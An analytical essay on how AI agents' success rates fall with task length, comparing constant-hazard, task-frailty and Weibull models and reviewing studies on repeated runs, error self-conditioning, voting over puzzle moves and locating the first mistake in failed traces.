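The uniform and concentrated tasks had identical success curves when the hard steps grew in proportion to length. The curves also match if hard steps turn up at random. Suppose each step, independently of the others, has a 2% chance of being hard. The agent fails 35% of hard steps and never fails an easy one. The chance that a step is hard and the agent fails it is 0.02 × 0.35, or 0.007. Averaged over many tasks of n steps, the success rate is

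(1 − 0.02 × 0.35)ⁿ = 0.993ⁿ

An agent with a 0.7% chance of error at every step has the same curve. The curve depends only on the share of steps that are hard multiplied by the agent's failure rate on them, so hard steps could be ten times rarer and the failure rate ten times higher without changing it, as long as that rate doesn't exceed 1. At that limit, the agent always fails on 0.7% of steps and always succeeds on the rest.

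The same result holds in continuous time, where it reproduces Ord's constant hazard. Let hard steps arrive at random at an average rate of μ per minute, and let the agent fail each one with probability q. The number of hard steps in a task of t minutes then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that occur independently at a steady rate. Summing over every possible number of hard steps j gives

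S(t) = Σ e^(−μt) × (μt)ʲ / j! × (1 − q)ʲ = e^(−μqt)

This is Ord's curve with λ = μq. An agent that meets one hard step every 100 minutes (μ = 0.01) and fails half of them (q = 0.5) has the same hazard as one that makes small slips at a rate of 0.005 per minute.

The equivalence requires a steady rate, so whether the curve flattens depends on what makes a task long. A long software repair may involve finding one fault and making many routine changes, while a longer project may consist of many repairs, each with its own fault to find.

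Repeated runs can reveal a difference that the average curve hides. With equal small slips, the agent has a 50% chance of success on every 100-step task. With hard steps scattered at 2%, some tasks happen to contain more of them than others:

| Hard steps in a 100-step task | Share of tasks | Success rate on each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.00 |
| One | 27% | 0.65 |
| Two | 27% | 0.42 |
| Three or more | 32% | 0.27 or less |

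If every task had exactly two hard steps, the average success rate would be 0.42 instead of 0.50. Scattering the hard steps across tasks raises the average because some tasks have none and always succeed. Differences in difficulty between tasks therefore raise average success, while differences between the steps of one task lower it. A wide spread of success rates among tasks of the same length would be evidence against every step having the same small chance of failure, but it wouldn't prove that the harder tasks contain a few hard steps, since every step in them might be somewhat harder.

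## The case that the mix of tasks shapes the curve

Ord noted in a footnote that some tasks may carry more risk per minute than others. Demographers have long worked on this kind of problem. When the members of a group differ in how easily they fail, the group's failure rate can change over time in a way that no single member's does. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in their endowment for longevity, a hidden difference they called frailty. They found that ordinary life tables, which ignore this difference, underestimate how fast individuals age.

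Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of people released from prison. The longer they have been out, the lower the rate at which they reoffend. This decline could reflect gradual reform, but it would also appear if nobody changed. Suppose 80% of those released reoffend at a constant rate of 0.06 per unit of time, and the other 20% at a constant 0.01. The average rate starts at 0.05. Most of the first group soon reoffend and are no longer counted. After 75 units of time, they make up only 9% of those who have not reoffended, and the average rate has fallen to 0.014.

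For agents, tasks take the place of people, and task length that of time. A frail task is one on which a particular agent has a high hazard. A test's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, but the same arithmetic applies if frail tasks are equally common at every length. The agent then fails nearly all the long frail tasks, so its successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the robust ones.

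### Two kinds of task

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step in half the tasks of a test, and a 5% chance at each step in the other half. Its average success rate on tasks of n steps is

S(n) = ½ × 0.999ⁿ + ½ × 0.95ⁿ

This success rate falls to 50% at about 57 steps. An agent that fails 1.2% of steps on every task has nearly the same 50% horizon, so the table compares the two.

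| Steps | Success on robust tasks | Success on frail tasks | Average | Success at a single rate of 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.61 | almost 0 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

A forecaster who knew only the agent's 50% horizon and assumed a single failure rate would overestimate its success on short tasks and greatly underestimate it on long ones. At 500 steps, the forecast would be too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

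The average hazard also falls. The chance of failing at the first step is 2.55%, halfway between the two rates. Among tasks with no failure in the first 10 steps, the chance of failing at the next step is 1.9%, and after 100 steps without failure it is 0.13%. The hazard on each task stays constant, but someone who saw only these averages might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

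Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give a general rule for this:

change in the average hazard = average change in the hazards − variance of the hazards

In the example, no task's hazard changes, so the first term on the right is zero. The two hazards each lie 0.0245 from their average, so the variance is 0.0006 and the average hazard initially falls by about 0.06 percentage points per step. The rule also implies that if the tasks' hazards differ enough, the average hazard falls even while the hazard within every task rises.

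### Many kinds of task

Real tasks won't come in just two kinds. Give each task a frailty z and let its hazard be z times a standard hazard λ, so the agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−zλt). Across tasks, z has an average of 1 and a variance of v. Vaupel and colleagues let z follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. Writing a for 1/v, the density of z is

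f(z) = aᵃ zᵃ⁻¹ e^(−az) / Γ(a)

where Γ(a), the gamma function, makes the total probability equal 1. The average success rate weights each task's chance of success by this density:

S(t) = ∫ e^(−zλt) f(z) dz = (aᵃ / Γ(a)) × ∫ zᵃ⁻¹ e^(−(a + λt)z) dz

The last integral has the same form as the one that defines the gamma function, and it equals Γ(a) / (a + λt)ᵃ. The two gamma functions cancel, leaving (a / (a + λt))ᵃ, or in terms of the variance

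S(t) = (1 + vλt)^(−1/v)

The hazard is the rate at which the logarithm of S falls, so differentiating gives

h(t) = λ / (1 + vλt)

The average hazard starts at λ and declines towards zero, even though each task's hazard is constant. If v shrinks to zero, all tasks are alike and S becomes Ord's exponential curve. The gamma distribution is mostly a convenient choice. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, recommend it because it is well known, takes many shapes and keeps the algebra manageable. They also show that other distributions with the same variance can give quite different results once few members of a population survive.

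The next table gives the 80% and 99% horizons as fractions of the 50% horizon.

| Variance of frailty | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1/69 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1/99 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1/148 | 0.28 |

For GPT-5, METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at 0.18 times the 50% horizon, and gives a success rate of 0.24 on tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon. A constant hazard with a frailty variance of about 2 comes close to both figures. That variance implies a wide but not absurd spread, in which a tenth of tasks would have a hazard at least 2.7 times the average and another tenth about a sixtieth of the average or less.

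The middle row, where v is 1, is METR's logistic curve with one particular slope. The success rate is 1 / (1 + λt), so each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) draws on older mathematics to show that every flatter logistic curve can also be produced exactly by some mix of tasks with constant hazards. A logistic curve has this slope or a flatter one if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's curve meets this condition on METR's figures but narrowly misses it in Zhao's own fit to METR's data, where the ratio is 0.29. Zhao doesn't report how uncertain that ratio is.

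### Hamilton's Weibull curves and Ord's reply

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton made the formal comparison that Ord had asked for, using the Weibull curve:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale of length, and the shape parameter κ sets how the hazard changes with length. The hazard at length t is (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ−1), which is constant when κ is 1, falls with length when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1. When κ is 0.6, for instance, each doubling of length lowers the hazard by 24%.

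Hamilton found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result in February and gave up the constant hazard rate. He was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have changed his mind, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. He also noted that the shape parameter had hardly changed as models improved, so progress had come almost entirely from the scale parameter.

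Compared with a constant hazard, a shape parameter below 1 makes short tasks look riskier and long tasks more feasible. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a shape parameter of 0.6 cuts the 99% horizon from 35 minutes to about two minutes.

Even that figure depends on the choice of curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull and METR's logistic fitted about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. He was also puzzled that the fit gave Claude Opus 4.5 much the same shape as other models. Its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average, so he had expected a shape closer to the human one.

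### Does the hazard fall within a task?

Hamilton and Ord both take a shape below 1 to mean that an agent that gets through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. This might be because the hard steps come early, when the agent is working out what to do, or because the agent builds up tests and notes that help it catch later errors.

METR's data can't show directly whether the hazard falls within a task, since they don't record when a failed run went wrong. A falling hazard along the curve means only that an extra hour of length lowers the success rate less among long tasks than among short ones, and a mix that includes some frail tasks would produce that pattern on its own. Ord made this point in a 2025 footnote, but his 2026 post concludes, without returning to it, that the hazard falls within tasks.

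Zhao shows that the curve is weak evidence of how the hazard changes within a task. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but the rates differed between tasks, a fitted Weibull curve had a shape of 0.53, lower than any Hamilton found for leading models. Zhao also proves that, if frailty multiplies a task's hazard, the fitted shape is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. A fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise steeply within each task, and more data of the same kind would not rule any of these out.

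Evidence from the low human shape has the same weakness. METR's human figures mix people as well as tasks, so frailty alone should make the shape lower for humans than for agents.

### Running the same task again

Running the same task more than once supplies some of the missing information. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent's average success rate at 100 steps is 0.46. If all 100-step tasks were equally difficult, it would complete the same task twice in a row 21% of the time. It does so 41% of the time, because a task that it completes once is almost certainly a robust one.

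In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents eight times each on the same 150 problems from SWE-bench Verified, to prepare for an experiment that replays runs from the middle. Both agents used the same harness, but the first ran on the model Qwen3.6-27B and the second on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
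| Share of all runs that succeeded | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Tasks solved in all 8 runs | 77 | 14 |
| Tasks solved in 2 to 6 runs | 21 | 44 |
| Tasks solved in no run | 28 | 65 |

If the first agent had a 0.68 chance of success on every task, it would solve about 7 of the 150 tasks in all eight runs and would almost never fail a task in all eight. If the second agent had a 0.34 chance on every task, it would leave about 5 tasks unsolved in all eight runs, instead of 65. Differences between tasks this large rule out a model in which all tasks in a benchmark are equally risky.

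They also don't support the purest form of the mix-of-tasks view, in which chance plays no part. The first agent had both successes and failures on 45 tasks (30%), and the second on 71 (47%). Some of the 77 tasks probably still carry an appreciable risk of failure too, because an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task has a 43% chance of solving it in all eight runs.

Frailty depends on the agent as well as the task, since the smaller model reliably solved less than a fifth as many problems as the larger one. Some of the smaller model's failures may be due to the limit of 100 steps per run, which it reached in 48% of its runs, compared with 8% for the larger model. Others may be due to flawed problems, which OpenAI's audit found in SWE-bench Verified.

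These counts show that rerunning an agent may not make it reliable. The first agent never solved 28 of the problems in eight attempts, so even someone who could always recognise a correct solution would have obtained solutions to only 122. If the agent had had the same chance of solving every problem, eight attempts would almost always have included a success.

METR's data show the same tendency. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when one agent attempted the same task several times, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent.

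Moss (2026) points out in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that a spread this wide also gives "80% success" two meanings. An agent might succeed 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or it might average 80% over all tasks of that length. The average is harder to reach, because the agent can't score above 100% on robust tasks to make up for its failures on frail ones. According to Zhao, the difference moves the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten in Moss's model.

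### A test for hazards within tasks

Large differences between tasks could coexist with a hazard that also changes during each task, so the counts above don't refute Hamilton's reading. Zhao found a way to test it with repeated runs. If a task has a constant hazard, completing it twice is exactly as likely as completing a task of the same frailty that is twice as long:

(e^(−zλt))² = e^(−zλ × 2t)

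This holds for every value of z, so it also holds for the average over any mix of frail and robust tasks. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent completes a 200-step task 41% of the time, and it completes a 100-step task twice in a row just as often.

If the hazard fell during each task, the second half of the longer task would be safer than a fresh run of the shorter one. A single run would then have to be more than twice as long as the shorter task to be as risky as two runs of it. If the hazard rose, the single run would have to be less than twice as long. The ratio of the two lengths therefore indicates whether the hazard rises or falls during a task, which the success curve alone can't do.

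Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's data. Among the leading models, the median multiple was about 1.3 in the older release and 1.4 in the newer. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval was entirely above 2, so Zhao found no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. For all five leading models in the older release, the interval was entirely below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. In the newer release, nine of ten leading models had intervals below 2 when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only those whose human time METR had measured.

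A multiple below 2 might mean that the hazard rises as a task goes on, for example because early mistakes make later steps harder. But the multiple would also be below 2 if the agent almost always completed some tasks and almost always failed the rest. If it did so without exception, a second run would add no risk and the multiple would be exactly 1. The test also assumes that tasks of every length have the same distribution of frailty. If longer tasks also tend to be harder per minute, the success curve drops faster and the multiple shrinks, even if the hazard stays constant within each task. Faults shared by a batch of runs would also lower the multiple, by making the runs agree more than the task alone would.

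The all-or-nothing explanation seems at least as likely as a rising hazard, given how often repeated runs agree. Zhao notes that separating the two would require experiments with the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include. The test does undermine the claim that agents become safer as a task goes on, since the success curve can't establish it and the repeated runs don't support it.

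### Long runs and hard tasks

The mix of tasks can also mislead researchers when they compare the lengths of runs. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents that had each attempted nearly all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified once. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. This is what one would expect on the small-slips view.

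They then compared agents on the same problem. On the 416 problems that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents took an average of 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of those problems, or 63%. The first result arose largely because every agent takes more steps on harder problems and also fails more of them, so long runs and failures go together even if the extra steps do no harm.

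Some problems are also much harder for agents than the time they take humans would suggest. There were 55 problems that none of the 19 agents solved, and 12 of those required changing no more than ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had expected four of the 12 to take less than 15 minutes and the other eight less than an hour. When success is plotted against human time, problems like these lower the success rate on short tasks for reasons that have little to do with the agent's error rate per step.

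The same-problem comparison is also confounded, because it compares different agents. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more problems overall, as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing, so the longer runs may come from the better agents. Each agent attempted each problem only once, so the runs can't show whether the same agent does better or worse on the same problem when it takes more steps.

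## Do agents fail at long sequences of easy steps?

Repeating one easy step many times separates the effect of length from that of difficulty more directly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) does this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge.

### Keeping a running total

The researchers gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57. The sequence of words is the plan, so the model never has to decide what to do next. A step here means one lookup and one addition.

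The first experiment tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first turn.

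A 50% success rate over 15 turns corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per turn. At a constant 99%, a model would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns, so the later turns must have been harder than the first. One reason is that the total starts at zero, so the first answer is just the number in the dictionary. When Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately, models remained almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two given numbers, but slowly got worse at adding given numbers to a running total. Models can be less reliable at two easy operations when they have to combine them and keep track of the result.

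### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Accuracy kept falling over the turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported, so an earlier error in the total did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. Either the length of the conversation or its own earlier mistakes made the model less accurate.

To find out, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every past answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, the most likely continuation may be another wrong answer.

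Increasing model size fixed only the first problem. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which they are trained to reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The history also omits the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by leaving less to imitate. Instructing Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Showing a model only the most recent turns reduced it, but that works only if those turns contain everything the model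 needs.

For models that answer immediately, these results contradict the assumption that slips are independent, since one mistake makes another more likely. They don't refute the product rule, which uses each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Nor can self-conditioning explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early. A single mistake counted as failure, so that result depends only on the model's accuracy after an error-free history.

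Self-conditioning matters more when an agent can recover from its mistakes. Repairing errors lets it handle longer tasks, but the benefit shrinks if the repaired errors make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues read the annotations of failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning. Thinking may also protect an agent less than it protects a model adding numbers. It can stop a model from imitating a wrong answer, but it doesn't restore a file that the agent has overwritten.

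In a final experiment, the models received many words at once and had to report only the sum. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add up more than six words. Reasoning models handled far longer lists. The last column of the table gives the error rate per step that would produce each result if the rate were constant.

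| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

Newer models have replaced all four, so these 2025 scores are not a current ranking. They still show how much the error rate on the same easy step can differ between leading models of the same period.

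The number of steps doesn't fully describe a task's length, either. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed but varied how many words they gave the model per turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while a Gemma3 model did worst with turns of medium length.

### The dispute over puzzles

The running total was partly a response to a dispute about puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size, including the Towers of Hanoi. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they had room for more. Giving them an explicit procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded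 that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, for instance, the rules make it impossible for six or more pairs of people to cross in a boat that holds three. The Towers of Hanoi can be solved at every size, but the solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk. At about ten tokens per move, the full list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens.

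That limit can't explain most of the failures, because most models failed before they reached nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. Lawsen attributes these failures to models cutting long answers short, and one model did write that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

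Writing such a program shows that a model knows the procedure, but not that it can carry out 32,767 moves itself, because the computer does that part. Sinha and colleagues likewise distinguish planning (deciding what to do) from execution (doing it). They argue that the models in the puzzle experiments knew the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. Giving the models an explicit procedure didn't help, which supports this argument, because a model that lacked only a plan should have improved when it received one. Whether a failure of execution counts as a failure of reasoning depends mostly on how reasoning is defined.

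The collapse is still too abrupt for a constant error rate to explain. Meyerson and colleagues describe a success rate that is high up to five or six disks and close to zero soon after. Since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, a constant error rate would roughly square the success rate. A model that solved the six-disk puzzle 90% of the time would solve seven disks 81% of the time, eight disks 66% and nine disks 43%. Something else must have caused part of the drop, perhaps answers that ended early or an error rate that rose as the answer got longer.

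### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues avoided a growing history by giving each move of the 20-disk puzzle to a separate model call. Under their voting rule, first-to-ahead-by-k, they collected answers until one had k more votes than any other.

The worst case for this rule is one in which all the wrong attempts agree with each other. Let each attempt be right with probability p, and take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer winning. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones and the second has k more wrong than right, so the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, which gives

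P(vote is right) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing the puzzle is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows the result for 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.35 | 0.999 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.99 | almost 0 | 0.34 | 0.99 | almost 1 |
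| 0.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.98 |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and completed the puzzle without an error. Voting remains practical on long tasks because each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of a right decision by p/(1 − p), so the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

The rule works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. In the worst case, p must be above 0.5. If p is 0.4, a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time, but voting until one answer leads by three succeeds only 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten succeeds less than 2% of the time. Voting nearly eliminates small slips, but it makes failure more likely at a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

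The method also needs steps that someone can separate and compare. Each Hanoi move has one correct answer, which can be worked out from the current position, the previous move and the rules. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so they tested execution rather than what they call insight. An agent repairing software has to decide where to look and what to try. Several choices are often acceptable, so ten sensible attempts might all differ and receive one vote each. The million-step result shows that length alone doesn't make failure inevitable, but it is still unknown whether the same method would work for most of what agents do.

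### Hard steps among identical moves

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried one call per move on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of n red checkers and a row of n blue ones, separated by one empty cell, must swap places by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than the Towers of Hanoi requires with the same number of disks. The prompt again supplied a winning strategy.

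In the Towers of Hanoi, with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini erred at most 8% of the time on any move. Voting can correct errors this infrequent. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers per colour, it failed more than half the time on a few moves. GPT-5.2 had the same problem at some puzzle sizes. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 finished the puzzle, first with a vote on each move and then with LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé developed in response.

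| Checkers per colour | Moves | Success with voting | Success with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always completed the 288-move puzzle and never completed the 255-move one. An error rate that depends only on length could not produce this pattern. The pattern is much stronger evidence for hard steps than the one Towers of Hanoi move that needed 18 votes.

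However, the hard moves weren't important decisions. On its hardest moves, o4-mini mostly went wrong when writing down the new position, leaving out one checker from a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The models in the study had trouble with largely different moves. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent these mistakes, so the difficulty may come from how the prompt represents the board rather than from the puzzle.

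Difficulty also depended on where the model started. In the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right only half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD uses this effect when repeated attempts at a move disagree. It has the model predict the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote among those predictions. On the 255-move puzzle, this used five to six times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

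These results suggest that it is hard to test the effect of length while holding difficulty fixed. The moves in Checkers Jumping all follow the same rules, and someone who tested a random sample of them would probably conclude that they were easy.

### Making realistic tasks longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks that are closer to ordinary agent work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They lengthened tasks either by inserting necessary steps, such as checking permissions before changing a file, or by joining several separate tasks into one. For websites and operating systems, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run.

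They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success typically fell slowly at first and then sharply, at a different length in each domain. With the robot arms, it fell steeply from the start:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second level | Third level | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

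If the second level consisted of two tasks as easy as the first, with nothing else to do, the product rule would give success rates of 0.86 and 0.93. The actual rates were less than half as high, so the added work can't have been equally easy. Wang and colleagues point out that joining tasks creates extra work, such as checking that a later action hasn't disturbed an earlier result. In one failed run, the agent tried to pick up a second cube with a gripper that was still holding the first. It needed to put the first cube down, a step that wouldn't have been necessary if each task had ended with picking up one cube. The robot agent also had to write its whole plan in advance, so it couldn't notice and correct the problem.

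The choice of starting tasks may also exaggerate the drop. A task that GPT-5-mini completes 80% of the time is likely to pass a baseline run and enter the benchmark as one the model can do. Some failures on the longer versions will then come from the original task rather than the added steps.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. An agent might fail at planning by deleting a backup before the data transfer has finished, or at memory by buying a refurbished product, after a long search, when the user had asked for a new one. They used a language model to sort failed runs into seven categories and compared its labels with a human expert's on 40 runs. Agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although two human experts agreed less with each other, at 0.61.

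The evidence that the types of failure change as tasks get longer is weaker than the evidence that these failures are common. Wang and colleagues' main chart of failure types combines runs of all lengths within each domain, so it can't show a change from short tasks to long ones. Their categories also partly assume this change, because they describe forgetting, running out of memory and accumulating errors as problems found mainly in long tasks.

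Still, the refurbished product illustrates how length could make an easy step hard. An agent can easily choose a new product just after reading the instruction, but it may do so much less reliably fifty pages later. An experimenter could measure the difference by giving an agent the same choice early in some runs and late in others, with no mistakes before the choice. Sinha and colleagues did essentially this when they compared accuracy at turn 1 and at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they tested only the task of keeping a running total.

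## Can readers of a trace find the step where a run went wrong?

Researchers have read the traces of thousands of failed runs to look for the mistake in each, and many of them use a definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones change so that they continue correctly from the new action. If the run would now succeed, step t is a decisive error. A run may contain several, in which case the earliest counts:

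t* = the smallest t for which the failed run would succeed with step t corrected

Suppose that in step 3 the agent repairing the shipping fee opens the wrong file, the one containing the display function, and edits it in step 4. The run would have succeeded if the agent had opened the right file in step 3 or gone back to the search results in step 4. Step 3 is the decisive error because it comes first.

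A decisive error in this sense can differ from the decisive step, where the chance of success fell most, because the definition assumes that everything goes well after the correction. Taken literally, the definition picks out the first mistake in almost any failed run, even if the agent soon repaired it, because correcting that mistake and everything after it leaves a run with no mistakes. In a run with two unrelated fatal mistakes, it picks out only the first, although the run would still have failed if only that mistake had been corrected. In practice, labellers look for the mistake that seems most serious.

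### Labels without reruns

Zhang and colleagues used the definition to build Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents that take turns on one task. Of these, 126 are runs of up to ten steps by automatically assembled teams. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the traces. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion.

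The experts didn't rerun anything to check that correcting the chosen step would have saved the run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that researchers commonly define the cause of a failure by what would have happened if a step had been different, but identify it from the transcript alone. One exception is Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 labels produced by replaying the opening steps of runs and planting one error in each.

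A second reading of Who&When suggests how uncertain the original labels are. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the model Claude read 88 of the runs and find the earliest fault that led to each failure. Claude chose the same step as the experts in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier steps were usually plans or lists of facts that already contained a wrong assumption, and the experts had chosen a later step that acted on it. The two readings used slightly different criteria, so some disagreement was to be expected.

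Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in the data. In 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the team's lead agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. An agent may well have made a serious mistake earlier in these runs, but correcting it might not have prevented the filter from stopping the lead agent.

### First mistakes in 2,518 runs

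*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind that spans several types of work. It covers 1,851 runs on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench and related benchmarks, and 102 on BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. TRAVERSE, a public benchmark, consists of 1,423 labelled runs selected from these.

Rahman and colleagues call a step a mistake if it meets three conditions. It must be a decision that changes the state of the task, so reading a file doesn't count. It must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. And it must lead away from any path that could still solve the task. They allow for a later step to offset a mistake, so the last condition evidently includes steps the agent can recover from, although its wording seems to rule out recovery.

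Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third resolved disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first two annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. For the science runs, the annotators also saw suggestions from language models, which may have raised the agreement.

Two figures in the table come directly from the paper, and the other two follow from its totals.

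| | With a first mistake | With no first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 343 | 808 |
| Failed | 779 | 588 |

A first mistake often does not decide the outcome of a run. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake, and nearly a third of all solved runs contained one.

Rahman and colleagues write that "a long-horizon run typically derails at a single step" and call the first mistake the decisive event, but their own counts support this for at most 57% of failed runs. The other 43% have no identifiable turning point, and in software work that share is 50%. Even in the 57%, the first mistake may not have caused the failure.

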